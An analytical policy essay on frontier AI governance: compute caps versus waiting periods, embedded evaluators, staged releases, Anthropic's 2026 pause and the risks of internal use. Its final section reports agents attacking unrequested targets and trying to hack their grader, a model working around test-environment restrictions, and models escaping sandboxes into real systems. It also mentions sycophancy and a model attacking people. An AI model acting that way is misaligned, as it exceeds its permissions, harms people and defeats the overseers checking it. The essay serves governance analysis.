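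A formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses helps to explain why a cap might do more than a wait. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45,

where labour includes work done by AI. If a new model would increase a company's research labour by 20%, having to do without it makes progress about 10% slower, since 1.2^0.55 ≈ 1.11. In an example from Larsen and Dean, research on capabilities takes 64% of a company's computing. Cutting that to 15% would reduce progress to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52% of its earlier speed. The exponents are rough, and a company's total computing power would keep growing under the cap.

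elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and a combination to be best. The cap would slow progress immediately, while the wait would have more effect in the long run. elifland is Lifland, whose organisation published the cap proposal, so this is not a neutral comparison, though it does admit that the two are close.

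*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) offers some evidence that companies don't need to cut capability research to do more safety research. In its economic model, a company can instead use computing that would otherwise serve customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early lowers it to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. These results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces benefits, which nobody can yet measure well.

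### Whether a wait leads to better testing

A rule that barely delays superintelligence could still improve testing a lot. Anthropic postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. According to The Straits Times, the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but six weeks of security work is much more valuable than the short delay suggests.

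For testing, it matters more whether the slow tests fit into the wait:

| Wait | What evaluators could finish |
| --- | --- |
| 10–14 days | A batch of automated tests with a written report, or METR's time-horizon measurement if nothing goes wrong |
| 28 days | About three weeks of outside testing, as with GPT-5, and a report |
| 60 days | The sessions of an eight-week laboratory trial, with four days left for analysis |
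| 90 days | The same trial, with 34 days for analysis |

Anthropic's 14 days are therefore enough for little more than quick tests. A 90-day wait could be long enough for a human trial if the researchers had already recruited the volunteers and obtained ethics approval.

A long enough mandatory wait would also give the company less reason to avoid a long trial. In the earlier illustration, a 56-day trial cost $112 million because it delayed the release. If the law prohibited release for 60 days anyway, the trial would cause no extra delay, and the company would pay only for the trial itself. But the rules that Amodei and annawang propose restrict use inside the company. Under Amodei's rule, a company could sell a model to the public on the first day while it waited to use the model for research, so evaluators testing it for public release would gain no time.

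A rule that only sets a minimum number of days also doesn't ensure thorough testing. A developer could comply by running two days of automated tests and waiting for the remaining days to pass. The rule could address this by listing tests that developers must complete by the end of the period, similar to the Code's requirements on elicitation and computing. Amodei's separate principle of compulsory outside testing could also help ensure thorough testing.

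A minimum wait can also discourage developers from fixing flaws. Suppose evaluators find a flaw on day 50 of a 60-day wait and the developer retrains the model. Under annawang's rule, the repaired checkpoint has a new fingerprint, so its wait starts again, which gives the developer a reason to prefer the flawed version. Submitting checkpoints frequently doesn't remove this incentive, because any repaired version has to wait the full period. One solution would be a shorter wait for a repaired version that is no more capable than the original, provided that the evaluators repeat the affected tests.

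In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), Lifland argues that even rules about waiting need audited records of how companies use their computing power. Otherwise, a company could break the rules by using a model on unmonitored computers during its waiting period. The auditor's fingerprint shows when the checkpoint existed, but not how it was used afterwards.

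Instead of a fixed testing period, a rule could set a condition, such as a ban on release until the safeguards reach a certain standard. Amodei favours rules of this kind because they reward companies for making their models safer, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Unlike a fixed period, a condition allows the release date to depend on what the tests find. But someone has to judge whether the company has met the condition, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid constant disputes. Combining a minimum wait with a condition would guard against both hasty approval and pointless delay after the wait is over, but it would not resolve those disputes.

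Any of these rules would have drawbacks for users and companies, as would any other delay. Some critics also fear that an American slowdown could let China catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An evaluator who gets a model two weeks before its release has to learn the company's systems, build the tests, run them and write up the results in that time. A study that needs three weeks of preparation, two weeks of testing and one week of analysis, for example, won't fit. Evaluators who work inside the company can prepare during training and run the whole study on an early checkpoint. When the final model is ready, they can repeat the parts whose results are most likely to have changed.

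Continuous access also allows studies that aren't tied to any release. METR's investigation of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic took months and needed internal data, so no test of a single model could have replaced it. Embedded evaluators can see how the company monitors its own models, and they might learn of a serious bug in a test version sooner than METR learned of the one that made it repeat its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

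Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of the September plan. Anthropic has since given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what Johnson quotes as "employee-like access", and OpenAI began its own programme in November. Amodei's proposed law would require all frontier AI companies to give such access. The evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices were good enough and check that they worked as the company described. Lifland, who disagrees with much of the essay, supports this part.

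One argument for embedding outsiders in AI companies is that the companies write their own safety reports, and someone working inside can see what a report leaves out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

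The public may still not see the full report. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's October assessment, and OpenAI had the right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. Some redactions are justified, because companies have legitimate secrets and a description of a security weakness could help an attacker, but readers can't tell these from redactions that merely suit the company. A regulator that received the full report could compare it with the published version, and evaluators could at least publish how many of their conclusions the company had removed.

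The *Code of Practice for GPAI* requires independent evaluators to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and to be free of its control when reaching conclusions. People who work for months in a company's offices, on its computers, could find that standard hard to meet, especially if the company can end their access after an unwelcome report. The developer also must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission. This rule protects against a company training its model on the tests, but compliance is difficult to guarantee when the tests run on the company's own systems.

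### Releasing a model to a few users first

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to help them secure their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

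Safeguard testing continued between the two releases. Anthropic's paid search for jailbreaks of its biological weapons classifiers began on 20 April, seven weeks before the general release, and lasted until September, three months after it.

Trusted users apply the model to real software and can report what it achieves, which gives evidence that a test can't. This is especially useful when a model solves nearly all of the available hacking tests, as Mythos Preview did. But these users have no wish to attack anyone, so the programme shows little about how well safeguards would hold against people who do. It also can't show how the model treats ordinary users, such as lonely teenagers or people asking about their health.

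A different kind of limited release gives the model to a small random share of ordinary users. Suppose a model has ten million conversations a day and fails in a certain way in one of every 100,000. If the developer releases it to everyone and takes five days to notice, there will be about 500 failures. If only 1% of users have it, there will be about five over the same period, and the chance of at least one is still 99%. Monitoring will miss some failures, though, and if it detects only a fifth of them, the chance of noticing any falls to 63%.

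A limited trial reveals only what the developer measures. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small number of users in April 2025, and their reactions supported releasing it.

Some failures appear only after general release, whatever the developer does beforehand. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during an AI Security Institute evaluation in July, a month after the model's launch. Testing after release is also the only way to check a forecast, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. A human trial that finishes too late for the release can still lead the developer to strengthen the safeguards or hold back the next model.

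### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Amodei's November essay describes three separate delays, which news reports sometimes combined. First, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found to be below the standard that more capable models require. This pause has no fixed length. Second, it limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Third, it postponed the training run described above. The Straits Times reports that the training delay did not follow any security incident, and that Anthropic will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

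The pause, which came soon after Anthropic sold shares to the public, is the clearest case so far of a developer holding back models because its safeguards were not ready. But only Anthropic can decide when the classifiers are good enough. In *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a critic made the same objection to OpenAI's pause over GPT-6 Astra. A company can follow its process perfectly and outsiders still learn nothing, the critic argued, because it never published the standard for resuming work. The critic recommends publishing the criteria before the decision. For Anthropic, that could mean stating the highest rate at which its automated red-teaming system may succeed against the classifiers.

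Amodei hopes that voluntary steps like this will lead other companies to do the same, which the essay calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence and that Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. If no rival pauses, users can get similar abilities elsewhere, and the main benefit is the extra time for Anthropic's own evaluators.

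### What a developer can undo after release

Testing after release protects people only if the developer can act on the results. OpenAI was able to replace the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for all its users in about 24 hours because it ran the model on its own computers. A developer in this position can also add a classifier, suspend an account or withdraw a feature, so it can reasonably leave some tests until after release if the failures they might find would be mild and easy to notice.

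Once the weights are public, these options disappear. People can keep their copies, remove the safeguards by further training and pass the result on. Releasing a better version doesn't help, because anyone who wants the dangerous one can keep using it. The EU Code reflects this in its security rules, which apply until the developer securely deletes the weights or publishes them. Any thorough test that could change the decision to publish should therefore come before then, and it should cover the model without its safeguards. Limiting access for a few months first would give evaluators more time, but publishing the weights would still be irreversible.

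Theft of a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, except that the developer doesn't choose when it happens. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable risk because they could be stolen.

Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people have done with it. Someone who has already received instructions for making a weapon still has them, and a hospital whose records have leaked can't make them secret again. Developers can reasonably wait until after release to learn about problems such as sycophancy or unnecessary refusals. But while a limited release reduces the number of people who could use a model to help make biological weapons, it can't replace testing for that risk beforehand.

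### Why use inside the company counts

A developer may already be using an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and handle confidential data. METR argues that this internal use can carry unacceptable risks of misuse and misalignment, and that governments and companies should stop treating unreleased models as completely safe. It recommends testing earlier in development and forecasting a model's abilities before training it.

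Events in 2026 support that view. Ball summarises an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI has described a long-running model that spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its test environment, where earlier models had given up. According to Johnson, models from several companies escaped from internal test environments over the summer and in some cases broke into real systems.

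A delay before public release does not reduce these risks. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and argues against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. One worry is that the company can use the unreleased model to build its successor, while outsiders judge the danger from an older and weaker one. If each model takes 70 days to build and the company holds every release back for 140, the public will always be at least two models behind.

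This objection applies to Project Glasswing. It applies to Anthropic's release pause too, but less so, because Anthropic also restricted internal use of one model and delayed its next training run. The objection is also the best argument for the waiting periods that Amodei and annawang propose, which restrict what the company itself may do with a new model.

Even those rules leave a gap, because they permit safety testing from the first day, and some of the summer's escapes happened during tests. A thorough hacking evaluation gives a model tools, computing power and a reason to attack something. Evaluators therefore need to run quick checks of the test environment, and of the model's tendency to break out of it, before starting the long evaluation.
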